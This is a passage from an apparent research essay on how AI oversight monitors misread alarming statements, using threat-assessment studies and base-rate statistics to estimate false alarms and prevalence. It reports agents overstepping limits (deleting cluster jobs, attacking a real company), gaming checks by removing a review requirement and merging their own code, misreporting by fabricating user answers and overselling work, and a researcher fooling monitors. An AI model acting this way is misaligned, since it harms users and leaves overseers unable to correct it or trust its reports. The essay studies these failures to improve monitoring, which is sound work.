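Even the lowest rate for ordinary traffic is 180 per million. Williams and colleagues looked at some of the real conversations that the separate copy had mistaken for tests. In most, users were informally trying out what the model could do or wanted help with school assignments. A developer who measured the rate of these remarks in alignment tests and assumed the same rate in ordinary traffic would overestimate it by a factor of between 67 and about 1,500.

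The rate also changes from model to model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude in its own scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3%. But when asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified the scenario as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. A monitor that flags spontaneous mentions would therefore raise fewer alarms on the newer model even though that model is no less aware of being tested, so developers should measure the rate again with each release.

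The rate depends partly on the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real sessions between the institute's staff and Claude Code to separate remarks prompted by the task from those prompted by an artificial environment. A task that makes a model wonder whether it is in a test will probably do the same in real use, so those remarks are part of the normal background.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same comparison to a model called Beam. Beam remarked on testing about as often in most of the developer's safety tests as on real users' prompts. The exception was a set of jailbreak attempts, where Beam sometimes wrote that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developer thinks this may be good because it may help Beam resist the attempt. A monitor that treated every such remark as suspicious would penalize the model for noticing an attack.

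### Odd vocabulary and over-eager acts

Some alarming statements are hard to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers," "disclaim" and "illusions" in its chain of thought, often without a clear meaning. An invented line in this style, "we disclaim the result for watchers," could mean that the model will add a caveat for its readers or that it plans to deny the result to its overseers.

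Training that rewards only the final answer does little to keep the reasoning in normal English, so a word can drift from its usual sense. A monitor that assumes the dictionary meaning may flag harmless reasoning as a plot. Telling the monitor to ignore such words would be risky, because they may sometimes mean what they appear to. Reviewers can compare many harmless transcripts that contain a word and see what the model usually does next. To do this, they would need to know how often each word appears in ordinary traffic, and no such figures seem to be public.

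The remaining cause is over-eagerness. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space deletes a folder it assumes nobody needs, and a colleague loses a week of results.

The cybersecurity incidents Anthropic investigated are far more serious and still fit this description. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable from the exercise network and its name matched the fictional target's, and went ahead with the attack. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in any of the incidents. If a monitor for scheming had flagged these transcripts, the flags would have counted as false alarms, although no developer would want to miss the incidents.

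### Anthropic's flag rates

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview is unusual in giving flag rates for real traffic. The traffic came from the company's own staff, who used the model for research, programming, training other models and security work. Two kinds of monitor, both built on the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, checked it afterwards.

The completion-only monitor received the model's output, including its chain of thought, but not the prompt. It covered all output from the most common agent programs and 5% of other output that showed signs of tool use. It flagged 1.2% of this traffic.

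The prompt-and-completion monitor read a quarter of the exchanges in which a common agent program took an action, much smaller shares of other traffic, and everything the completion-only monitor had flagged. An earlier version, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, flagged 0.3%, and a later version that reasoned before answering flagged 1%.

The monitor's flag rate was 0.3% during the model's early internal use and 1% with reasoning during later use, so the traffic may have changed as well as the monitor. The extra flags may be false alarms, real misbehavior that the earlier version missed, or some of each. The increase therefore doesn't show that reasoning made the monitor three times as prone to false alarms.

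The figures also don't show directly how much seeing the prompt helps a monitor, because the monitors covered different parts of the traffic. The completion-only monitor's 1.2% is higher than either of the other figures, as one would expect if the prompt explains some alarming output, such as the thriller writer's dialogue. But the prompt-and-completion monitor also received everything the other monitor had already found suspicious, which would raise its flag rate unless Anthropic left those cases out of the calculation.

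Both monitors judged single completions or exchanges, so the figures are presumably rates per completion. At 60 completions per session, a 1% rate would produce at least one flag in 45% of sessions if flags were independent, and in fewer if they cluster.

The flags also include real misbehavior. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found several instances of dishonesty that had otherwise gone undetected. The monitors also flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, but a later filter that focuses on the most serious risks probably removed them before they reached a researcher. Anthropic considers the deletions clear violations of what the user wanted and would have liked its system to report them.

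The 1% is therefore a sum. Let m be the share of exchanges with lesser misbehavior, c the share of those that the monitor flags, and f the share of entirely innocent exchanges that it flags. Leaving out the very rare cases of harmful intent,

flag rate = mc + (1 − m)f

If 0.5% of exchanges contain lesser misbehavior and the monitor flags 80% of them, they account for 0.4 percentage points of a 1% flag rate, and the false-alarm rate f is about 0.6%. If only 0.05% contain it, f is about 0.96%. A published flag rate of 1% is consistent with both values. The flag rate could also fall over time because the model behaves better, even if the monitor has not improved.

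Figures from OpenAI suggest that m may not be negligible. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, their grader found fabricated facts in about 268 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.2. In about 35 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. It is unclear whether the model means to deceive anyone by doing this. Consumer chat is very different from the work agents do inside Anthropic, but rates of this size would account for a noticeable part of a 1% flag rate if a monitor's instructions covered such behavior.

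A flag rate also depends on what the monitor looks for. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. This first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The 1.9% is close to the flag rates on internal traffic, but it mostly shows how often web addresses appear in transcripts.

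The April rates describe the monitors and traffic of that time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that by August the prompt-and-completion monitor ran on a newer model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. Internal traffic may also contain an unusually high share of harmless transcripts that look alarming, because people who work on AI safety and security often discuss sabotage and deception, so the rate for ordinary customers could be lower.

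### A census of alarming statements

Nobody seems to have published counts of each kind of alarming statement in harmless transcripts, along with how often monitors flag each kind. Williams and colleagues come closest, with rates for test awareness and 20 kinds of misbehavior in ordinary chat, but they do not count rejected plans, villains' dialogue or odd vocabulary.

A developer could run such a census on records it already has. It would randomly sample whole transcripts from each product over several months and limit how many come from one account, so that one novelist could not dominate the fiction count. A language model with deliberately broad instructions would mark every passage that might belong to one of the six causes. Reviewers would check a sample of the marked passages and read some transcripts in which the model marked nothing. They would record separately what kind of statement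 each passage contained and whether the transcript showed harmful intent. They would not know whether the production monitor had flagged the transcript.

The sample would have to be large. At 0.018%, the rate of explicit remarks about alignment tests in ChatGPT, 10,000 transcripts would contain about two examples and a million would contain about 180. Williams and colleagues calculated a similar requirement for detecting new kinds of misbehavior. For any kind that occurred in about 0.003% of cases or more, they wanted at most a 0.5% chance of finding fewer than ten examples. That required around 700,000 samples, in which a kind of misbehavior with a 0.003% rate would appear about 20 times on average.

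Outside researchers could start with public data such as WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to release in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had newer models write new final answers to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private traffic. Researchers could do the same with a model whose chain of thought they can read, and count the alarming statements in it. Chat data from those years contains little agent work, though, so researchers would need a separate source for over-eager acts.

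With the results, a developer could break a false-positive rate down by cause. If each transcript has one main cause, then

f = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆b₆

where each a is the share of harmless transcripts with that kind of statement and each b is the share of those that the monitor flags. Suppose that reasoning about oversight occurs in 0.12% of harmless transcripts and the monitor flags half of them. That adds 0.06 percentage points to the false-positive rate. If rejected options occur in 2% and the monitor flags only a tenth of those, they add 0.2 points. The developer would then do better to work on how the monitor handles rejected options, even though it is right about them nine times out of ten.

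## What alarming statements by people predict

Counting alarming statements in harmless transcripts shows how often each kind misleads a monitor. The weight a statement deserves also depends on how often it appears in real cases, but developers have few confirmed cases of a model intending harm. By contrast, researchers in threat assessment, which tries to identify people who are moving toward an attack, have spent decades comparing what people said with what they later did.

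### Making a threat and posing one

The US Secret Service, which pioneered threat assessment to protect the president and other leaders, studied all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949. Between 1992 and 1997, researchers gathered each person's criminal, court and mental health records and interviewed 24 of them. Fein and Vossekuil (1998) used the results in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* to correct the common belief that the people who make threats are the people who attack.

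None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat. Of all 83, fewer than a tenth had made a direct threat to the target or to the police. But two-thirds had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

Threat assessors therefore distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues define making a threat as communicating an intent to harm the target in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*. A person poses a threat if their behavior indicates that they are thinking about an attack, planning it or building the capacity for it. Someone who sends a judge a threatening letter and then forgets about it has made a threat without posing one. A person who buys a rifle and learns when the judge leaves work poses a threat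 even if they never tell anyone what they intend.

Leakage means telling a third party about a plan to harm someone, or writing about it where others may find it. A person who means to attack has a reason not to threaten the target directly, because a threat puts the target on guard, while confiding in a friend is less risky.

Besides leakage, Fein and Vossekuil looked at preparation. An attacker has to choose a target, find out where the target will be, get a weapon and study the security. Most of the 83 people they studied had done several of these things, and their ideas had developed over weeks, months or years. An investigator who hears an alarming remark therefore looks for signs that the person is moving from an idea toward an act.

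Personal traits were much less useful. Vossekuil and colleagues describe the most widely accepted profile of a presidential assassin in 1975: a slightly built man between 20 and 40, born abroad, unemployed, solitary and deluded. That year Sara Jane Moore shot at President Ford. She was a stocky American accountant in her mid-40s with a son and no history of delusions. The profile would also have fitted many men who never attacked anyone.

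Fein and Vossekuil do not advise investigators to ignore threats. Many people who made threats may have gone no further because the police or someone else responded quickly, and those people would not appear in a study of attackers and near-attackers. This may be part of why direct threats were rare among the 83.

### What studies of attackers leave out

The two-thirds figure is a sensitivity, the share of real cases that show a given sign. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States* (2018) found a similar figure, with 56% of 63 people who carried out shootings between 2000 and 2013 having leaked their intent to someone else. Neither study can measure specificity, because neither includes people who said similar things and did nothing. James, Farnham and colleagues likewise note in *Threats to public figures and association with approach* (2022)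 that studies of attackers can't show what proportion of all threats lead to violence.

Suppose ten people in a population of a million will carry out an attack, and seven of them leak the plan. If one in 1,000 of the others says something that sounds the same at some point, about 1,000 harmless people will have made such a statement, and 0.7% of everyone who makes one will be an attacker. If one in 100 does, the share is 0.07%. A study of only the ten attackers would report 70% leakage in both cases.

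Hindsight makes even the sensitivity hard to estimate. After an attack, investigators search the attacker's past far more thoroughly than anyone searches an ordinary life, and they read ambiguous remarks knowing what followed. According to *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases*, fellow students who heard such threats beforehand mostly underestimated them, taking them for jokes or not believing that the speaker could carry them out.

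A better design compares attackers with people who caused concern but did not attack. Researchers have done this with the TRAP-18, a checklist of 18 signs for assessing potential lone terrorists. Eight of the signs are warning behaviors that tend to come shortly before an attack, and ten are longer-standing characteristics. Meloy and colleagues (2019) compared terrorist attackers with other people who had come to the attention of security agencies. Four warning behaviors were more common among the attackers:

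- planning and preparing for an attack,
- identifying with earlier attackers or seeing oneself as a soldier for a cause,
- a burst of activity related to the target, and
- signs that the person felt out of time and saw violence as the only option left.

Most of these signs appear in a person's actions at least as much as in their words. The comparison group was made up of harmless people who had seemed dangerous enough to investigate, which makes this evidence stronger than a comparison with the general public would be. But the researchers chose how many attackers and non-attackers to include, so the results still don't show how likely someone with these signs is to attack.

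### Threatening letters and later approaches

Attacks on public figures are so rare that a study that followed letter writers over time would probably record none. Researchers have instead studied which writers later try to approach the person they wrote to. *Threatening and otherwise inappropriate letters to members of the United States Congress* (Dietz et al., 1991) compared two groups of 43 people who had written disturbing letters. Those in one group had then pursued a meeting, while those in the other had only written. A 1989 report by Dietz and Martell on the same sample gives the share of each group whose letters had particular features.

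| Feature | Pursued a meeting | Only wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Any threat | 33% | 84% |
| Hate mail | 37% | 79% |
| Obscene letter | 2% | 26% |
| Polite tone | 81% | 41% |
| Politician cast as a rescuer or benefactor | 37% | 9% |
| Wish to meet face to face | 30% | 7% |
| Telephone calls as well as letters | 23% | 2% |

Threats of every kind were less common among the writers who went on to approach than among those who did not. Dietz and Martell put the real rate of approach at about 12%, compared with the 50% built into the sample. If that rate holds for letters to Congress, about 5% of the writers who threatened would go on to approach, compared with about 36% of those who did not threaten. A monitor that used hostile language to predict approaches would have flagged mostly letters from people who did not approach.

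But approaching someone is different from attacking them. Someone who writes politely to ask a senator for help has an obvious reason to visit the office, and most such visitors mean no harm. A review for the National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) treats people who approach and people who attack separately, partly because studies of the two groups have sometimes found different results.

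One study that James and colleagues review covered 4,387 files on threatening or otherwise troubling contacts with members of Congress. About 32% of all the cases involved a threat, compared with 21.5% of those in which the person made an approach and 42% of those in which the approach involved a weapon, an assault or an attempted assault. A case with a threat was therefore less likely than average to lead to an approach, but about 1.3 times as likely as average to lead to a violent one, which makes a threat a weak signal of violence.

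Results for other targets are no more consistent. Threats were not associated with approach among 214 people who wrote to Hollywood celebrities, but threats of physical violence were associated with approach among 271 celebrity stalkers. In studies of the British and Dutch royal families, letter writers who made threats were less likely to approach.

James and colleagues think these studies mixed people with different motives. They followed 126 cases forward in time and sorted them by motive. Particular types of threat were associated with a later approach in cases driven by a grievance, but not in cases where the person wanted a relationship with the public figure. When the researchers pooled all the cases, as earlier studies had done, the association disappeared. They also warn against concluding, as some readers did in the 1990s, that threats are irrelevant or even a sign of safety.

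Dietz and Martell tried to combine many weak signs into a score. Their best scale for celebrity cases gave or took away a point for each of more than 20 features of the letters. At the lower of two thresholds, it flagged 84.1% of the writers who approached and 38.3% of those who did not. In the study sample, where half the writers had approached, 69% of the flags were correct. Dietz and Martell then worked out what would happen in the full archive of 1,442 writers. The scale would flag about 630 of them, of whom 143 would approach, so only 23% of flags would be correct. It would miss another 27. (Dietz and Martell print 29.4%, which is the ratio of true to false flags.)

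Some signs also worked in one setting but not in another. Dietz and Martell examined 28 features that predicted approach for either celebrities or politicians but not both. In the other group, ten of them pointed the opposite way and seven made no difference. A developer who tunes a monitor on one kind of traffic, such as coding sessions, and runs it on another should expect some of its signs to fail in the same way.

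### Threats in schools

School threats are common enough for researchers to track how many students carry them out. The largest body of work comes from Virginia, where Dewey Cornell's group at the University of Virginia wrote guidelines for school staff in 2001. They define a threat as any communication of intent to harm someone, including a gesture. A team that usually includes a principal, a psychologist, a counselor and a police officer interviews the student and any witnesses, then decides whether the threat is transient or substantive.

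A student's threat is transient if it expresses anger or frustration, or is a bad joke, and passes once the student has had time to think. It is substantive if it reflects an intent to harm that lasts beyond the moment. Papers collected in the Virginia Youth Violence Project's *Threat Assessment Research Publications* explain that teams can't tell the two apart by wording alone, and that they treat a threat as substantive when in doubt. *Scheming in the wild* did the opposite and classified doubtful cases as ordinary error, because the researchers wanted to avoid overstating a trend, whereas a school wants to avoid missing a dangerous student.

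The first field test covered 35 schools with about 16,000 students. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* reports that the teams evaluated 188 threats in one school year and judged 70% transient and 30% substantive. Researchers later interviewed the principals and found no case in which a student had carried out the threat. Zero out of 188 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

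Virginia made threat assessment teams compulsory in schools in 2013, which allowed a much larger study. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) analyzed 1,865 threats against other people in the 2014–15 school year. Teams classified about two-thirds as transient or low risk. In 97% of cases there was no known attempt to carry out the threat. Schools judged that they had averted 49 attempts and that students had carried out 13 threats, mostly in fights or assaults. One student stabbed another with a pen, but nobody was seriously injured.

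Other studies have found higher rates. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,126 cases from Florida, of which 10.9% led to an attack and 38 involved a serious injury. CNA (2026), a US research organization, cites one study of 844 cases in which 2.5% of students attempted violence and another of 621 cases in which 17% did. Studies can differ in which students schools refer and what they count as an attack, so no single rate describes school threats in general.

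The teams' judgments helped predict attacks. In Florida, about a third of substantive threats involved an attack, compared with fewer than a tenth of transient ones. Even so, about two in three substantive threats there led to no attack. In the 844-case Virginia study, the odds of an attempt were 36 times as high for substantive threats as for transient ones. That ratio may be somewhat inflated, because a team that knows a student tried to carry out a threat is unlikely to call it transient. When researchers classified 148 of the Virginia cases again from written summaries, they agreed with the schools 70% of the time.

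These figures don't show what would have happened if the schools had done nothing. Teams notified the student's parents in 82% of the 2014–15 cases and increased their monitoring of the student in 55%. Cornell and Maeng acknowledge that they cannot tell whether these steps prevented attacks, since many of the threats were not serious to begin with. Cornell also led the work of developing the guidelines that many of the studies evaluate, as the report discloses.

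### Screening for suicide and for spies

A program that screens everyone faces a much lower base rate than a school team, which starts with students who have already said something alarming. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models from 17 studies covering more than 14 million people. Most of the models scored 0.80 or better on measures of overall accuracy, but in most cases no more than 1% of the people a model flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. A flag may still be useful if the response is an offer of care, which does little harm to someone who did not need it.

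The National Research Council's polygraph report shows how the threshold affects this problem. In its hypothetical example, 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Threshold chosen to | Spies flagged | Other employees flagged | Spies missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
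| Spare innocent employees | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, investigators would have to clear about 200 innocent people for every spy they found. With the second, they would have to clear about 20, but most of the spies would pass the test. No threshold on it would have given the agency a short list made up mostly of spies.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, before committing suicide. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack.

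OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that its automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes OpenAI as saying it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities." The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning." The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

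*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but company leaders decided against it. Edelson also quotes the standard in force at the time, which required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others."

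The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had named the attacker. OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it will get better at detecting people who evade bans and will set up direct contacts with the authorities. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI also said it would change its thresholds so that a case like this one would lead to a referral. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologized for not alerting the police.

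The monitor worked, since it flagged the account and people read what it had found. The failure came at the last stage, when reviewers applied a standard that required the threat to be imminent. The attackers Fein and Vossekuil studied developed their ideas over weeks, months or years, so such a standard will exclude many people who are not yet close to acting. It is unknown whether the police could have prevented the shooting if they had received a referral in June 2025.

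The right standard is harder to determine. The shooting shows that a missed case can lead to eight deaths, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI should refer every account that looks similar. People know about this account because of what its owner did later, which is the same kind of selection as in a study of attackers. Judging the new standard would also require knowing how many people with similar accounts never hurt anyone, and how a police visit would affect them.

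### How far the comparison with people goes

Preparation is better evidence than hostile language, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. Suppose an agent checks whether its commands are being logged, copies a password it doesn't need and mentions neither in its report. A monitor should give that more weight than a violent sentence with no related action, even if the agent's wording is mild throughout. A scheming model, like an assassin, would also have reason not to announce its plans to the people who could stop it.

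The rates of leakage found among attackers, 56% or two-thirds, can't establish how common it is in models. It might be more common, because a chain of thought is more like a diary than a threat, and a developer can usually read all of it, whereas an attacker chooses what to confide and to whom. It could also be rarer, because training can remove it, as it did in OpenAI's reward-hacking experiment.

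Monitoring AI transcripts involves far more text than assessing threats in schools. In 2017–18, a Virginia school assessed about seven students on average, and its team could interview all of them. It is unusual for a person ever to describe a plan to kill someone, but a model that produces millions of transcripts will sooner or later write almost any alarming sentence, so finding one somewhere among them means little.

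Threat assessors also follow one person over time and look for escalation. Most AI sessions begin without any memory of earlier ones, so an ominous remark in one session does not normally lead to preparations in a later one. The closest equivalent to following a person is following a single long agent session, or several sessions linked by notes and files the agent leaves for itself.

In another respect, models are much easier to study than people, because researchers can restore a session to the point just before or just after an alarming statement and run it again many times. If they restart an agent 300 times from the sentence "I could switch off the audit log" and it never does so, the true rate for that situation is probably below 1%. They can also delete the sentence to see whether the agent behaves differently, or change the task to see whether the same words lead to action only under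 certain conditions, as James and colleagues found with grievances. The runs take place in a sealed copy of the environment, so nobody has to step in, and intervention doesn't make the results hard to interpret as it does with the school figures.

Lim and Neo's audits, which continued real coding sessions from a chosen point, show that part of this is already practical. But the copy has to be convincing, since a model that recognizes a simulation may behave better than it would in real use. Ruling out rarer behavior also takes many more runs. Researchers would need about 300,000 runs without a single case to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

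The last important difference is how soon a threat can be carried out. School teams have time to talk to parents and witnesses because most students who make a threat do not act on it at once. An agent can write that it will delete a database and run the command seconds later. But a reviewer who reads the transcript afterwards can usually see whether the agent followed through. If an agent considers switching off the audit log and then goes back to its task, it has made the equivalent of a transient threat, whereas the threat was substantive if its next command edits the log settings. This check works less well when the harm is delayed, as with a flaw planted in code that nobody will run for months.

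## Estimating how rare real cases are

Threat assessment has no prevalence figure that developers could use for AI, so they have to estimate one from transcripts. They need a separate estimate for each kind of traffic and each definition of harmful intent, because changing either can change the prevalence a hundredfold. For example, an agent can skip a code review only in a project that requires one, and a chatbot that answers cooking questions has little to sabotage.

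### Two faults in 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) is one of the few measurements from ordinary use. Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behavior, used language models to judge about 8,600 sessions. More than half came from the public dataset *SWE-chat*, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Transluce measured two faults, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it leads the user to think that its work is better, more complete or better checked than the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission, for instance by turning off the tests that run before the project accepts new code.

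The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a detailed rubric for each fault. It recorded whether the fault was present, whether that was a tough call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases the judge had called severe, and then rewrote the rubrics. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check each severe case. It wrote the best argument that the fault was absent, weighed this against the original judgment, and decided whether to overturn it.

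| | Public sessions, any case | Public sessions, severe | Transluce's sessions, any case | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In one severe case of monitor evasion, a project required an approving review before anyone could merge code into its main version. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own code and put the requirement back. In a severe case of overselling, an agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up an answer each time and saved them all as the user's decisions. Milder cases can be trivial, such as an agent listing a menu link under "Verified working" although the link was on a page it could not see without logging in.

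Transluce compared the judge's results with a small set of hand-labeled transcripts but did not publish its precision. The 100 random sessions would have contained only about two severe cases of each fault, far too few to measure precision.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* shows how much verification can matter. Its first pass over 20,574 sessions, some of them also from SWE-chat, extracted 29,896 episodes in which a developer had apparently objected to what an agent did. A second pass rejected 46% of these as unsupported by the evidence, so without it the count would have been almost twice as high. Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. Transluce's verifier may have made a similar difference to its count, but Transluce does not report how often the verifier overturned the judge.

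The severe cases also include some without harmful intent. A case can be severe because of its consequences alone, and the rubric doesn't require proof that the agent knew its claim was false. Transluce found that agents often evaded checks because they were over-eager, reasoning that it was "pragmatic" to skip a step for a small change. Some agents knowingly misled the user, which counts as deceiving an overseer, but Transluce gives no separate figure for them.

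### How the setting and the definition change the figure

The rate of severe monitor evasion in Transluce's own 3,671 sessions rounds to 0.0%, so there was at most one case. The rate in the public sessions was at least 15 times as high, even though the same judge applied the same rubric.

Part of the explanation is that many sessions contain no check that an agent could evade. One user of the public dataset, whose instructions included detailed review rules, accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases. Leaving out those cases would lower the rate from 1.9% to about 1.1%. The dataset also comes from early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and nearly four-fifths of the sessions that Transluce judged used Claude Opus 4.6. The 1.9% rate is therefore weak evidence about other models or companies' private projects.

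Difficult work may also raise the rate. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports many such faults, but its author often gives agents very hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, and so expects the faults to be more common and more visible than in typical use.

Changing the definition has an even larger effect. These figures all come from real coding sessions, although the two studies used different mixtures of them:

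| What counts as a case | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Any breakdown that the developer objected to | roughly 40% |
| Any overselling | 34.7% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse, with an objection from the developer | 0.05% at most |

The first and last rows use data from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. The 40% is an inference from the study's figures on consecutive sessions. The last row reflects 11 episodes in 20,574 sessions, or about 1 session in 1,900 if each occurred in a different session. The rate in the first row is about 800 times the rate in the last.

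### Cheating on a task and seeking power

None of these definitions describes a model that pursues its own long-term goals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered that possibility in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to complete the task or appear to have completed it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR was not aware of any agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

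This fits what Transluce found in ordinary coding sessions. An agent that hides a failed test usually does so only to appear successful at its assigned task. A developer who treated the 1.9% as the prevalence of scheming would be counting a different and much more common behavior.

METR's finding doesn't show how common scheming is either. The incidents came from published reports, private disclosures by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Nobody knows how many transcripts they were drawn from, so there is no denominator for calculating a rate.

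It is also unclear how many attempts would have been discovered. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

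The prevalence of long-term scheming in real use could be zero, one in a million or somewhat higher. With no confirmed cases to count, a developer can only try to estimate an upper limit.

### What zero cases can establish

Suppose that a developer checks n transcripts and finds no cases. If the true rate is p and the transcripts are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

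(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n cases, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate at about 3/n. The rule works well when n is more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

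To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer must run it on 300,000 harmless transcripts without a single flag. Nobody has to read them all, because a monitor that flags nothing has made no false alarms. With one false flag, the requirement rises to about 474,000 transcripts, and with two, to about 630,000.

A monitor with a false-positive rate just below 1 in 100,000 will almost certainly fail this test, since it would raise about three false flags in 300,000 transcripts. Even a monitor with a rate of one in a million has only a 74% chance of raising none. A program that never flags anything would always pass, so the test is useful only alongside a measure of sensitivity.

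Using the rule for prevalence is harder, because the developer has to be able to recognize a real case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was as well as how many patients took part. If a search has sensitivity s, the upper limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(ns)

A search of 300,000 transcripts that finds nothing limits prevalence to at most 1 in 100,000 if it would catch every real case, 2 in 100,000 if it would catch half, and 1 in 1,000 if it would catch 1%. For scheming, the share of real cases caught (s) is the least certain number in the formula, because a scheming model would try to avoid detection. A larger search doesn't solve this, since even Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could only find incidents that left the traces it was looking for.

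The rule also assumes that transcripts are independent, but real sessions are not. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 51.9% of sessions had a misalignment episode when the previous session in the same code repository had one, compared with 33.6% when it did not. This is a correlation of about 0.18 between neighboring sessions. If 300,000 transcripts came from 3,000 repositories with 100 sessions each, and false flags had this correlation among all sessions in a repository, the standard adjustment for clustered samples would divide n by 1 + 99 × 0.18, or about 19. The sample would then be equivalent to only about 16,000 independent transcripts, and the upper limit would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000. False flags may cluster more or less than these episodes do, so it is safer to draw transcripts from as many users and projects as possible.

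### Correcting a flag rate for false alarms

When a monitor does raise flags, a developer can try to work back from the flag rate to the prevalence. With r for the flag rate and f for the false-positive rate, the earlier formula for the flag rate is

r = ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f)

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

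The correction is very sensitive to f when real cases are rare. Suppose that a monitor flags 1.2% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 90%:

| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.78% |
| 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1.2% | 0 |
| 1.3% | −0.11% |

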